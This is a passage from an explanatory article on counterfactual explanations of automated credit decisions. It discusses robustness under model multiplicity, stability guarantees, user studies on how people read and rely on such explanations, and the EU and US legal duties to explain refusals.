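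*Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) gives an example with three equally accurate classifiers. All three reject an applicant who wants to borrow at least £10,000 for no more than ten years. If he asked for less than £10,000, one of them would accept him. If he asked for a term of more than ten years, all three would. Each option changes one yes/no feature, so they are equally close by Hamming distance, but the longer term is the safer choice. The paper defines several grades of explanation on this basis. In the strongest, every model rejects the original case and accepts the changed one. A weaker grade still requires every model to reject the original, but only one to accept the change.

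A more robust change may also be larger. Suppose the bank in the running example could equally well have used

score = 0.04 × income + 0.14 × savings

with amounts in thousands of euros and the same threshold of 2.4. This model also refuses the applicant, whose €30,000 income and €4,000 savings give her a score of 1.76. After the €10,000 rise in the bank's explanation, her score would be only 2.16, so it would refuse her again. The nearest change that satisfies both models is €16,000 more income, at a distance of 2 instead of 1.25. If she can't manage a change larger than 1.5, no change will satisfy both.

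Jabbari addresses this last situation by looking for the best compromise within a fixed budget:

1. Give every model the same weight.
2. Find the affordable record with the smallest total loss, where a model's loss is larger the further its output falls short of certain acceptance, and each loss counts in proportion to that model's weight.
3. Raise the weights of the models with the largest losses, and repeat.

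The method aims to minimize the largest loss across the models. With a budget of 1.5, the best compromise in the example is €12,000 more income. The bank's own model would then accept her, but the alternative model would give her a score of 2.24 and refuse. The set of models can mix decision trees, linear classifiers and neural networks. In tests on one synthetic and five real datasets, larger budgets generally made valid advice easier to find, while requiring acceptance from a more diverse set of models could make it much harder.

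A more robust record, like a more realistic one, suits advice but overstates the shortfall, here as €16,000 instead of €10,000. If half of the equally accurate alternative models would have accepted the applicant as she was, her refusal depended partly on chance in how the bank's model was trained. No counterfactual can replace this information, and an explanation of the bank's model alone would not reveal it, so the official should also ask for the other models' decisions on the original record.

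### What holds around the reported case?

Even if the model doesn't change, an applicant will rarely end up with exactly the record in her explanation. Günther and colleagues, whose explanation cards appear in an earlier section, describe three assumptions she is likely to make. Let x₀ be her record, x_C the changed record in her explanation, f the score and t the threshold for acceptance.

- **Monotonicity:** if a change is enough, more of the same change is enough too. Formally, f(x_C + λe_j) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where e_j stands for one unit of feature j.
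- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the bank would still accept her if other details shifted a little. Formally, some box around x_C, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, contains only accepted records.
- **Stability around the input:** the same change would work for similar applicants. Formally, for every x in some box around x₀, f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀).

A counterfactual can fail all three conditions. Günther and colleagues show one that does, for a random forest of 20 trees trained on US census data to predict income.

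Their two theorems use a definition of an informative explanation from *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* The definition starts with all the continuous scoring functions that fit what the reader knows. For each random draw of records and labels, it measures how well the best of these functions can match the labels. An explanation is informative if learning it makes this match worse on average, because it must then have ruled out some possible behaviour of the model.

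By the first theorem, a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative. Knowing that the bank accepts one particular record adds a single point. Random draws will almost never hit that point, and a continuous function can pass through it while varying freely elsewhere. Monotonicity alone doesn't help, because it adds only a line, which random draws also miss. By the second theorem, either kind of stability is enough, because it constrains the function throughout a box, which has volume, so some draws land inside it.

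The first theorem depends on the reader knowing only that the bank's model is a continuous function with scores between 0 and 1. An applicant who knew that the bank used a linear points system would learn much more from one accepted record, since a linear function can't curve around that record. The second theorem's requirement is easy to meet, because a box of any size counts. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that most people would find a tiny box useless, so they want the card to state the box's size.

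Stability also conflicts with nearness. If a bank lends at £45,000 or more, every range around that nearest accepted income includes slightly lower incomes, which the bank refuses. The same is true of the exact nearest case under L1 or L2 whenever the changed features are continuous, because a small step back towards the applicant's record gives a nearer record, which the search would have returned if the bank accepted it. A provider that wants a stable explanation must therefore report a case some way past the boundary, such as £46,000, even though this overstates the shortfall by £1,000. Alternatively, it can report the nearest case and state that the bank would refuse anything closer, which also informs the applicant about a whole region of refusals.

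### Producing an explanation card

An earlier section quoted two parts of the card for the South German Credit data, the savings advice and the warning about checking accounts. The applicant also learns from the card that larger savings would work and that her housing and other credits make no difference. Changes to her job or her number of dependants might alter the result. According to the card, similar applicants, meaning people under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, would receive the same advice.

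Günther and colleagues found the counterfactual with DiCE and took the regions from a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree is a group of records, defined by ranges of feature values, that all get the same decision. Suppose one leaf accepts everyone with an income above €25,000 and savings above €8,500, and another refuses everyone with the same incomes and smaller savings. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and savings of €4,000 is told to save €5,000 more. This advice works for anyone it moves into the accepting leaf. Shifting that leaf down by €5,000 of savings and keeping the part that overlaps the refusing leaf therefore gives the refused applicants who could use the same advice, those with incomes above €25,000 and savings between €3,500 and €8,500.

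A region from a single leaf can be too narrow, because the leaf next to it may also lead to acceptance. On another card, for a model that predicts income, the advice to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week holds as long as the person's education goes no further than a master's. The guarantee doesn't cover a doctorate, but she might misread that limit as evidence that a doctorate would count against her.

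The main drawback is the extra analysis, which requires access to the model. This analysis is easy for one decision tree. A random forest or a neural network has no single leaf to read off, so the provider has to prove that the model accepts every record in a box, or settle for testing a sample of them. Text templates can then fill in the card automatically, but each explanation method and each use needs its own design. Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help providers meet transparency duties under the EU's AI Act, which a later section covers. They leave it to future user studies to test whether applicants who receive a card misread their explanations less often. A card also describes only the current model, so it offers no protection if the bank replaces that model.

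### Five kinds of counterfactual

A better distance function can't provide the guarantees that a card adds. Amgoud and Cooper reach this conclusion from nine axioms, each a property that someone might want from an explanation method, and show that the axioms separate five kinds of counterfactual. Their example is a program that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach on any hot day, the mountain on a mild day if the friend likes climbing or on a freezing day if she likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise.

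| Kind | What it identifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values that every case with this decision has | "Hot", for the beach |
| Local necessary reason | Values in this case whose replacement by any others changes the decision | "Mild", for a climber on a mild day |
| Global sufficient reason | Values that always rule out this decision, including any the case already has | "Freezing and skiing", against the cinema |
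| Sceptical sufficient reason | Values new to this case that always rule out the decision | "Hot", against the cinema for a reader on a freezing day |
| Credulous sufficient reason | New values that change the decision in this case, though perhaps not in others | "Skiing", against the cinema for the same reader |

Changing the friend's preference to "skiing" changes the program's recommendation because the day is freezing. On a mild day, the program sends a skier to the cinema too. Changing the weather to "hot" changes the recommendation whatever the friend likes. Each counterfactual changes one feature, so a method that counts changes ranks them equally.

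Amgoud and Cooper prove that every method that minimises a distance returns credulous sufficient reasons. Replacing L1 with L2, or a standard deviation with a MAD, changes which of these reasons the applicant receives, but the result is still a statement about one changed record. The method may return a sceptical reason by chance, as it might with "hot" here, but the distance can't be used to tell that reason from the others.

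They also list seven combinations of axioms that no method can satisfy for every model and every case. One concerns consistency between applicants. A bank can't guarantee both that everyone it refuses gets the same explanation and that the explanation contains only values that differ from each applicant's own. Between them, the refused applicants may have every possible value of every feature, and then any value in the explanation would already belong to at least one of them. The result rules out only a general guarantee, so a particular bank's model may still allow both.

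Another combination makes it impossible to always find a local necessary reason. Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, because they are short and cover many possible changes at once. In lending, they often won't exist. For example, an income of £30,000 is a necessary reason for a refusal only if every other income would have led to acceptance, but an income of £20,000 would also have led to refusal. Necessary reasons are more likely to exist for yes/no features, such as having a permanent job, where there is only one alternative.

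A credulous reason becomes a guarantee once the provider adds the facts that must stay the same. "Skiing" becomes "skiing, as long as it is freezing", which is a global sufficient reason. Ignatiev and colleagues compute explanations of this form, which divide the features into those that change, those that must keep their present values, and those that are free to vary. In a loan version of their example, a bank lends to anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a job and savings. An applicant who has only a job can qualify by building savings and keeping her job, or by finding a guarantor, in which case her job and savings don't affect the decision.

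Their definition doesn't need a distance function. In tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, Ignatiev and colleagues found these explanations practical to compute, and they generally changed no more features than popular methods that return a single record. They could therefore supply regions for explanation cards when the model isn't a single tree. For the linear bank in the running example, the guarantee fits in one sentence: an income of at least €40,000 would have been enough as long as savings didn't fall below €4,000. If many of a model's features interact, the list of facts that must stay the same could cover most of the application form.

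## Testing what people conclude from an explanation

A provider can run every check in the previous section without showing an explanation to anyone, but finding out what people conclude from one takes experiments. Few had been done when Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 methods in 2021. Researchers had tested only 21 of the methods on people, and had compared only seven with another method in a user study. Keane and colleagues objected that researchers used proximity as a stand-in for what people find plausible, without evidence that the two are related. For example, a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two, but people wouldn't find it a sensible comparison.

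Later experiments measure different outcomes, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Someone may prefer an explanation she learns nothing from, or trust a system more without making better decisions.

### Learning from the closest case

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether people learn more from the closest counterfactual or from a plausible one. Participants in an online game ran a zoo for aliens. In each of 12 rounds they fed the aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack then grew or shrank. Growth depended on the amount of plant 2, but only if the meal also included one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Participants didn't know this rule. After every second round they saw meals that would have worked better than theirs.

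One group, the closest group, saw the closest better meals. The other, the plausible group, saw only meals from the model's training data, which is one way to keep a counterfactual realistic. Kuhl and colleagues expected the realistic meals to help more. They recruited 100 people and excluded 26, mostly for careless answers, leaving 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds, by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations, but the groups didn't differ significantly when averaged over the whole game.

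Pack size measures the quality of people's decisions, and the evidence that the closest group understood more is weaker. A player could do well by copying the suggested meals without working out the rule. The game also multiplies each round's growth by the existing pack, so a small, steady advantage would show up most clearly at the end. When Kuhl and colleagues asked which plants mattered, the closest group got an average of 2.85 out of five right and the plausible group 3.21. That difference wasn't significant, but only the plausible group beat the 2.5 expected from guessing. The two groups found the explanations about equally helpful.

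Kuhl and colleagues suggest that realism didn't help because nobody knows what aliens normally eat. The plausible meals also differed more from what the player had just tried. A loan applicant knows a fair amount about incomes and savings, so the result may not carry over to her. The study still shows that restricting explanations to real cases can make them less useful to a learner. The game didn't compare distance functions, so the result doesn't establish which one a provider should use.

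### Which change people would choose

In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) measured people's preferences. In a pilot, 20 online workers considered 20 refused loan applications, each with two changes that would have led to approval. One change was nearer under plain L1 distance, with each feature divided by its range. The other was nearer under a version weighted by the researchers' guesses about how hard each feature is to change.

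The workers chose the change with the smaller plain distance 64% of the time, and the sparser change 69% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that neither measure captures preferences well enough. But they had selected only pairs on which the plain and weighted distances disagreed, so plain distance also predicted people's choices better than the weighted distance, which relied on the researchers' own guesses about difficulty. No single set of weights would have suited everyone, since one worker ranked education last among the five features, while another ranked it in the middle and put credit score last.

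The main study therefore estimated weights for each person. In a first interview, 41 people chose between two changes in each of 25 loan scenarios, and a statistical model turned each person's choices into weights. In a second interview, they compared the nearest change under plain distance with one that was nearer under their own weights, and chose the latter 80% of the time.

The interviewers also made a preferred change larger, step by step, until the participant switched to the alternative or refused both. Many people had firm limits. One ruled out raising their income by more than 20% because that would require a new job. Rounding the figures made no difference to participants, who chose the rounded version about half the time.

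Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a two-stage model of how people choose:

1. Discard any option that exceeds one of the person's limits.
2. Of the options left, pick the one with the smallest weighted distance, Σ w_k |x_k − x′_k| / range_k.

The applicant in the running example can qualify with €10,000 more income or €5,000 more savings. With ranges of €100,000 for income and €40,000 for savings, and equal weights, the distances are 0.10 and 0.125, so the model predicts that she will choose the income change. If she finds income twice as hard to change as savings, the income distance becomes 0.20 and the model predicts that she will choose the savings change. If she also rules out raising her income by more than 20%, the first stage eliminates the income change regardless of the weights, because €10,000 is a third of her income.

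The model correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84%). In all 32, both options were within the person's limits, so these choices test only the second stage. They also came from the interviews that inspired the model, and Choudhury and colleagues accept that this may make it look more accurate than it is. Even if the 32 choices were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 93%. The 80% figure is stronger evidence, and it supports the individual weights that Budde and colleagues propose for recourse. However, participants were choosing between imaginary options and did not have to earn the extra income.

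### How far the criticism of proximity still holds

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, asked 362 people whether they would accept suggested changes. According to a summary by Choudhury and colleagues, people's willingness to accept a change didn't correlate with its proximity or sparsity.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) measured perceived quality in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They showed 167 people a selection from 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Participants judged whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction was accurate. L1 proximity and the number of changed features each had a correlation between -0.1 and 0.1 with the average rating. Formulas that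 combined up to seven standard metrics usually predicted ratings worse than guessing the average.

Liedeker and colleagues also infer that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. This inference is shaky because 1 meant "definitely yes" on their scale and 4 meant "definitely no", so a low number was a good rating, and they don't mention reversing the scale before calculating correlations. If they didn't reverse it, the preferences run the other way. The overall correlations are weak in either case. But all 85 explanations came from one method, and within each topic the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

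These studies answer part of the 2021 criticism. Proximity under a standard distance poorly predicts which explanations people rate highly or would act on, and weights fitted to the individual predict this better. But none of the studies compares L1, L2, Gower and Mahalanobis distance on the same cases to see which best matches people's own sense of how far apart the cases are. They also don't test whether an official takes a small distance to mean a narrow refusal.

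Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that cost functions, too, had still not been seriously benchmarked from both a computational and a human perspective. They propose four tests and the use of language models in place of human labellers. The models' labels would need to be checked against people's own judgements, because Choudhury's participants differed widely.

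### Ranges instead of single points

The remaining experiments don't compare distances, so their findings concern the form of an explanation or explanations in general. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with an AI system's help. One group saw a single counterfactual, a set of feature values that would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000. Another saw a range for each feature, such as a span of living areas. A third saw scores for how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and a control group saw no explanation. Everyone went through three blocks:

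1. For 20 houses, they saw the AI's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction before seeing either.
3. For 30 more, they chose between their own estimate and the AI's.

In the first block, people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly more accurately than the control group, which saw no explanation. The difference between people who saw single counterfactuals and the control group narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior, but the experiment doesn't show that ranges work better than single counterfactuals, because the groups with explanations didn't differ significantly from one another.

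Röber and colleagues intended the first block to measure understanding, but it is also doubtful that it did, because participants could improve an estimate just by moving it towards the AI's figure. The second block is a better test because participants had to predict the AI's output themselves, and the groups didn't differ on it. But Choudhury and colleagues cite two other experiments, with more than 330 participants in total, in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions more than causal explanations or no explanation did.

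The third block measured trust through behaviour. People who had seen ranges chose the AI's estimate more often than the control group did, though not when the researchers hid three of the ten features. This extra reliance probably helped, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so they can't tell whether ranges would have made people equally willing to follow a bad model.

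### Mistaking the model for the world

In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish two easily confused questions that a refused applicant may have: "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". A counterfactual explanation answers only the first.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people keep the two apart. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a rented penthouse. They fell into three groups:

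- 30 people heard nothing about AI.
- 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom.
- 32 also read a counterfactual for each factor. One was that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse.

Participants rated, from 0 to 100, whether people with each factor tend to earn more, and whether they would advise Tom to acquire it in the hope of a higher salary. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, reading the counterfactuals didn't significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, but it made them more willing to recommend the factors to Tom. Renting a penthouse would only cost him money, because a penthouse is normally a result of a high salary. The counterfactuals made no significant difference for a degree or a change of sector, which people already tended to recommend.

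Tešić and Hahn explain the mistake by how people ordinarily use counterfactuals. When people say that a runner would have won if she had taken a different painkiller, they are blaming the painkiller she took. "If Tom had rented a penthouse, the AI system would have predicted a higher salary" has the same form, and a reader can easily overlook the words "the AI system would have predicted." The reader then forms a false belief about salaries, even though the sentence is true of the model.

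The experiment supports this account but doesn't quite rule out alternatives. People who saw only the prediction didn't know how much each factor affected it, while the counterfactuals showed that each factor alone would have changed the result. Another type of explanation with the same information might have had the same effect. The effect was also small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in responses.

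In a second experiment, with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn gave half of them a note saying that correlation isn't causation. For those who saw counterfactuals, the note added that the explanations described correlations the system had found, not what causes higher salaries. With this note, people who read the counterfactuals were no more willing to recommend the factors than people who saw only the prediction. A bank could easily add such a note to its letters, but it might work less well there. Participants saw the note again just before each set of questions, whereas an applicant may read a letter once and act on it months later.

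This confusion can arise under any distance function, but the function determines which feature the applicant mistakes for a cause. If the letter mentions savings, she may conclude that her savings make her a risky borrower.

### Reading "smallest" as "most important"

People also draw unsupported conclusions about the model from an explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured this in 200 people, using counterfactuals, feature-importance scores, pictures of the decision boundary and descriptions of the model's structure. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and one that it gave no information about. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than importance scores or pictures, but were also less likely to over-interpret them. For all four types, people who over-interpreted an explanation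 tended to be more confident than people who recognised its limits.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI system's decision on a credit limit. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest change had mattered most to the decision. That assumption would be wrong in the running example, where the income change is smallest under scaled L1 although savings have twice the weight in the score.

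The interviewers asked participants to name the three features with the biggest impact, which may have encouraged them to assume that the explanation contained the answer. But the mistake was hard to correct. One participant still thought that a feature's appearance in the counterfactual showed its importance, even after reading an explanation that gave the importance scores directly. The researchers then built a chatbot that warns users when their question goes beyond what an explanation covers. It helped in an online study with 316 people, but the researchers tested it only with importance scores and with curves showing how the prediction responds to one feature. It is unknown whether the chatbot would correct the mistake about counterfactuals.

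### Deciding whether to follow the system

An official who can override a model needs to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. If the model is usually right, an explanation that makes the official follow the model more often will improve decisions, even if the official is no better at spotting its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates the effect of following the model more often from that of spotting its mistakes better. Participants received advice from a system that combined several types of input and was right in 75% of trials. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate advice based on each type of input, an explanation in ordinary language, or both.

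The share of trials in which people rightly followed or rightly overrode the system rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 63.9% with the explanation and 66.9% with both additions. The rise came from following the advice more often. Across all conditions, the trials divided as follows:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant followed it | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Participant overrode it | 20.8% | 9.7% |

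People overrode 39% of the wrong advice, but also 28% of the right advice. They would have done better by always following the system, which was right in 75% of trials. If the system had been wrong more often than right, the same increase in compliance would have made their decisions worse.

One possible reason explanations don't expose more errors is that people barely read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which students would drop out of university. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, then made a final decision. Some also saw highlighting, a chart or text showing which features had influenced the suggestion. Across 283 people, accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final decision. The AI was right on 11 of the 15 students, or 73%, so here too participants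 did no better than if they had always accepted its suggestion. The accuracy figures include people who saw no explanation, so the improvement isn't evidence that explanations helped.

In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw that explanation and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with their first choice in every one of these cases, so they had little reason to read on. Throughout the study, people spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. This is a problem for oversight, because officials are least likely to catch an error from an explanation when they and the AI have both made it.

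Giving people reasons to doubt the advice may work better. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants saw reasons why the AI might be wrong, but only when their trust in it was high. This reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%, depending on the task. Showing the reasons all the time helped less, and in one setting it left people with high trust worse off than no intervention did. The benefit may not transfer to counterfactual explanations, because they describe a case in which the advice would have been different rather than argue against the advice.

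There is less evidence on counterfactuals and over-reliance. In *Show Me How* (2025), people used a chatbot that expanded on counterfactual explanations. The way novices used it suggested that they relied on it too much, but the study didn't measure this. Röber and colleagues did measure reliance, but with a model of fixed accuracy. An experiment to test whether counterfactuals help an official catch errors would need to compare cases where the model is right with cases where it is wrong. It would also need to vary the distance function, which affects how narrow a refusal looks.

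## Meeting legal duties to explain

European and American law both require some organisations to explain automated decisions. The main duties are these:

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that controls the personal data | The person the data describe | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision |
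| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The system's developer | The organisation using the system | How to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's developer | The people who oversee the system | What they need to interpret the output and override it |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
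| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender | The refused applicant | The specific principal reasons for the refusal |

None of these rules prescribes a distance function or requires the explanation to report an alternative case. The American rules come closest because their official commentary describes whom a lender may compare the applicant with.

### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

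Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also gives her the right to information about the logic behind the decision.

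The word "explanation" appears in neither article, only in a non-binding recital. Wachter and colleagues therefore doubted in 2017 that the GDPR gave people a right to have individual decisions explained, and they proposed counterfactuals as explanations that organisations could provide even without a legal duty.

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that, according to the Vienna court hearing her case, showed very good credit standing.

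An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", but that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies it. The explanation must set out the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data the company used.

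The Court then added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a cautious endorsement of counterfactual explanations, because the Court left the decision to the Vienna court, presented the approach as one acceptable option and didn't specify which variations to report.

A single nearest case may still not explain enough. If the bank in the running example tells the applicant only that €10,000 more income would have been enough, she can't tell that her savings also counted. For a linear model, the bank could tell her that her score was 0.5 below the threshold, that each extra €1,000 of income adds 0.05 and that each extra €1,000 of savings adds 0.10. This covers every variation in the two features and needs no distance function. A neural network rarely allows such a short description, so someone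 has to choose which variations to show.

The bank probably doesn't also have to disclose how it made that selection. The Court's wording covers the principles that an organisation applies to personal data to reach a result, such as a credit profile, but the bank runs its counterfactual search after reaching the result. An applicant could reply that an explanation isn't intelligible without the exchange rate between features. Her case would be stronger if the letter called the change "the smallest", because whether that is true depends on the rate.

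A company can no longer refuse access simply by claiming trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied access that would compromise a business secret, and the Court ruled this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

### What the AI Act adds

"Provider" has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in earlier sections. Under the Act, the provider develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer uses it. A bank that buys its credit model is therefore a deployer.

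The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's capacity to supply information that helps explain that output. If the software includes a counterfactual search, the bank should therefore learn that it exists and how to read its results. Günther and colleagues have this transparency duty in mind for their explanation cards.

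The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as appropriate and proportionate, to interpret its output correctly, to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and to disregard or reverse it. An official who sees that the nearest accepted record is 1.25 away from the applicant's can't judge whether the refusal was narrow without knowing the scales used to calculate that distance. There is a good argument that Article 14 requires the provider to disclose those scales if its system reports such distances, although the text doesn't mention distances.

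*Article 86* of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer of the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

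Article 86 can cover a refusal by an official who used a model's output because, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Court's reasoning about the GDPR should also guide Article 86. On that view, an explanation must enable people to recognise a possible violation of their rights and complain about it. A nearest case that omits an important feature would often fail this test.

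### When the AI Act's duties begin

In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. The official text on EUR-Lex sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as those for credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, part of an annotated copy of the Act, gives the same date for the right to an explanation.

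The right therefore already applies in law, but it may have no practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts organisations operating high-risk systems that are already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless the systems' designs change significantly from that date. Read literally, this would let a private bank keep using an unchanged credit model after 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court might read these provisions more generously, and the GDPR right continues to apply to automated decisions in the meantime.

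### Principal reasons in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require an American lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit-scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but the lender can't omit a principal reason just because its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to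 the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, applied them to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons even if its model is so opaque that they are hard to identify. In 2023 it added that a lender can't pick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if that reason is inaccurate. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check whether both circulars are still in force before relying on them. The duty applies either way because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, neither of which exempts complex models.

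### How a principal reason differs from a nearest case

In the running example, the applicant has an income of €30,000 and savings of €4,000. The bank lends at a score of 2.4, and she scores 1.9. Suppose people who just pass have an average income of €34,000 and average savings of €7,500, while the averages for all applicants are €40,000 and €8,000. The points are then:

| | Points for income | Points for savings |
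|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Average for people who just passed | 1.7 | 0.75 |
| Average for all applicants | 2.0 | 0.80 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 0.35 behind on savings and 0.2 behind on income, so the principal reason is insufficient savings. The nearest accepted record under scaled L1, however, has €10,000 more income and the same savings. Both statements are correct, because the principal reason is the feature on which she is furthest behind a comparison group, while the nearest record gives a change that would have reversed the decision.

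Correcting the principal reason for the refusal might not be enough to get the loan. If she raised her savings to the €7,500 average for people who just passed, she would score 2.25 and the bank would still refuse her. The nearest case gives her a target that would get her the loan, but it doesn't show that savings counted against her more than income did in this comparison.

The model has already converted income and savings into points, so the lender can select a principal reason without setting an exchange rate between them, but it still has to choose a comparison group. Compared with all applicants, she is 0.5 points behind on income and 0.4 behind on savings, so income becomes the leading reason. The lender could list both factors here, but if there were twenty, the choice of group could determine which four appear in the notice. A neural network doesn't award separate points for each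 factor, so the lender would also need a method for dividing the score among them.

### Who should choose the distance?

Where no legal rule specifies the similarity metric, either the organisation that issues the explanation or the developer that sold it the system usually chooses one. If the developer chose the metric, a bank using the system could be legally responsible for an explanation that depends on the rate at which the metric trades income against savings, even though nobody at the bank has seen that rate.

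The legal scholar de Vries argues in *“What if…?”-explanations* that this choice is normative even though it looks like a calculation. She imagines an online marketplace that bans a seller for suspected fraud. Mathematics alone can't determine whether a seller of a different gender is nearer to him than one with an extra year of schooling. Reporting every alternative could overwhelm him or reveal too much of the model, so someone has to choose which ones to report. De Vries accepts that such decisions are unavoidable, but objects when organisations present them as neutral.

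The best reason to let organisations choose the distance is that checking a file for errors and planning a new application need different scales, so a single compulsory distance would serve at least one purpose badly. Researchers also haven't established which distance best matches people's sense of similarity, so a regulator that picked one now could lock in a poor choice.

Requiring all lenders to use the same distance formula might not make their explanations uniform. If a regulator required L1 distance scaled by MAD, two lenders with identical models could still send the same applicant different explanations, because each would calculate MAD from its own customers' data. The regulator would also have to fix the scales, perhaps using national data, and those scales might not suit a lender with unusual customers.

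The organisation that chooses the distance has an interest in the result. It may prefer an explanation that avoids complaints or conceals an embarrassing feature, and because methods disagree widely, it has many valid explanations to choose from. A common rule for choosing the distance would limit this freedom. It would also help officials compare refusals, because a distance of 1.25 at one bank is not comparable to a distance of 1.25 at another that uses different scales.

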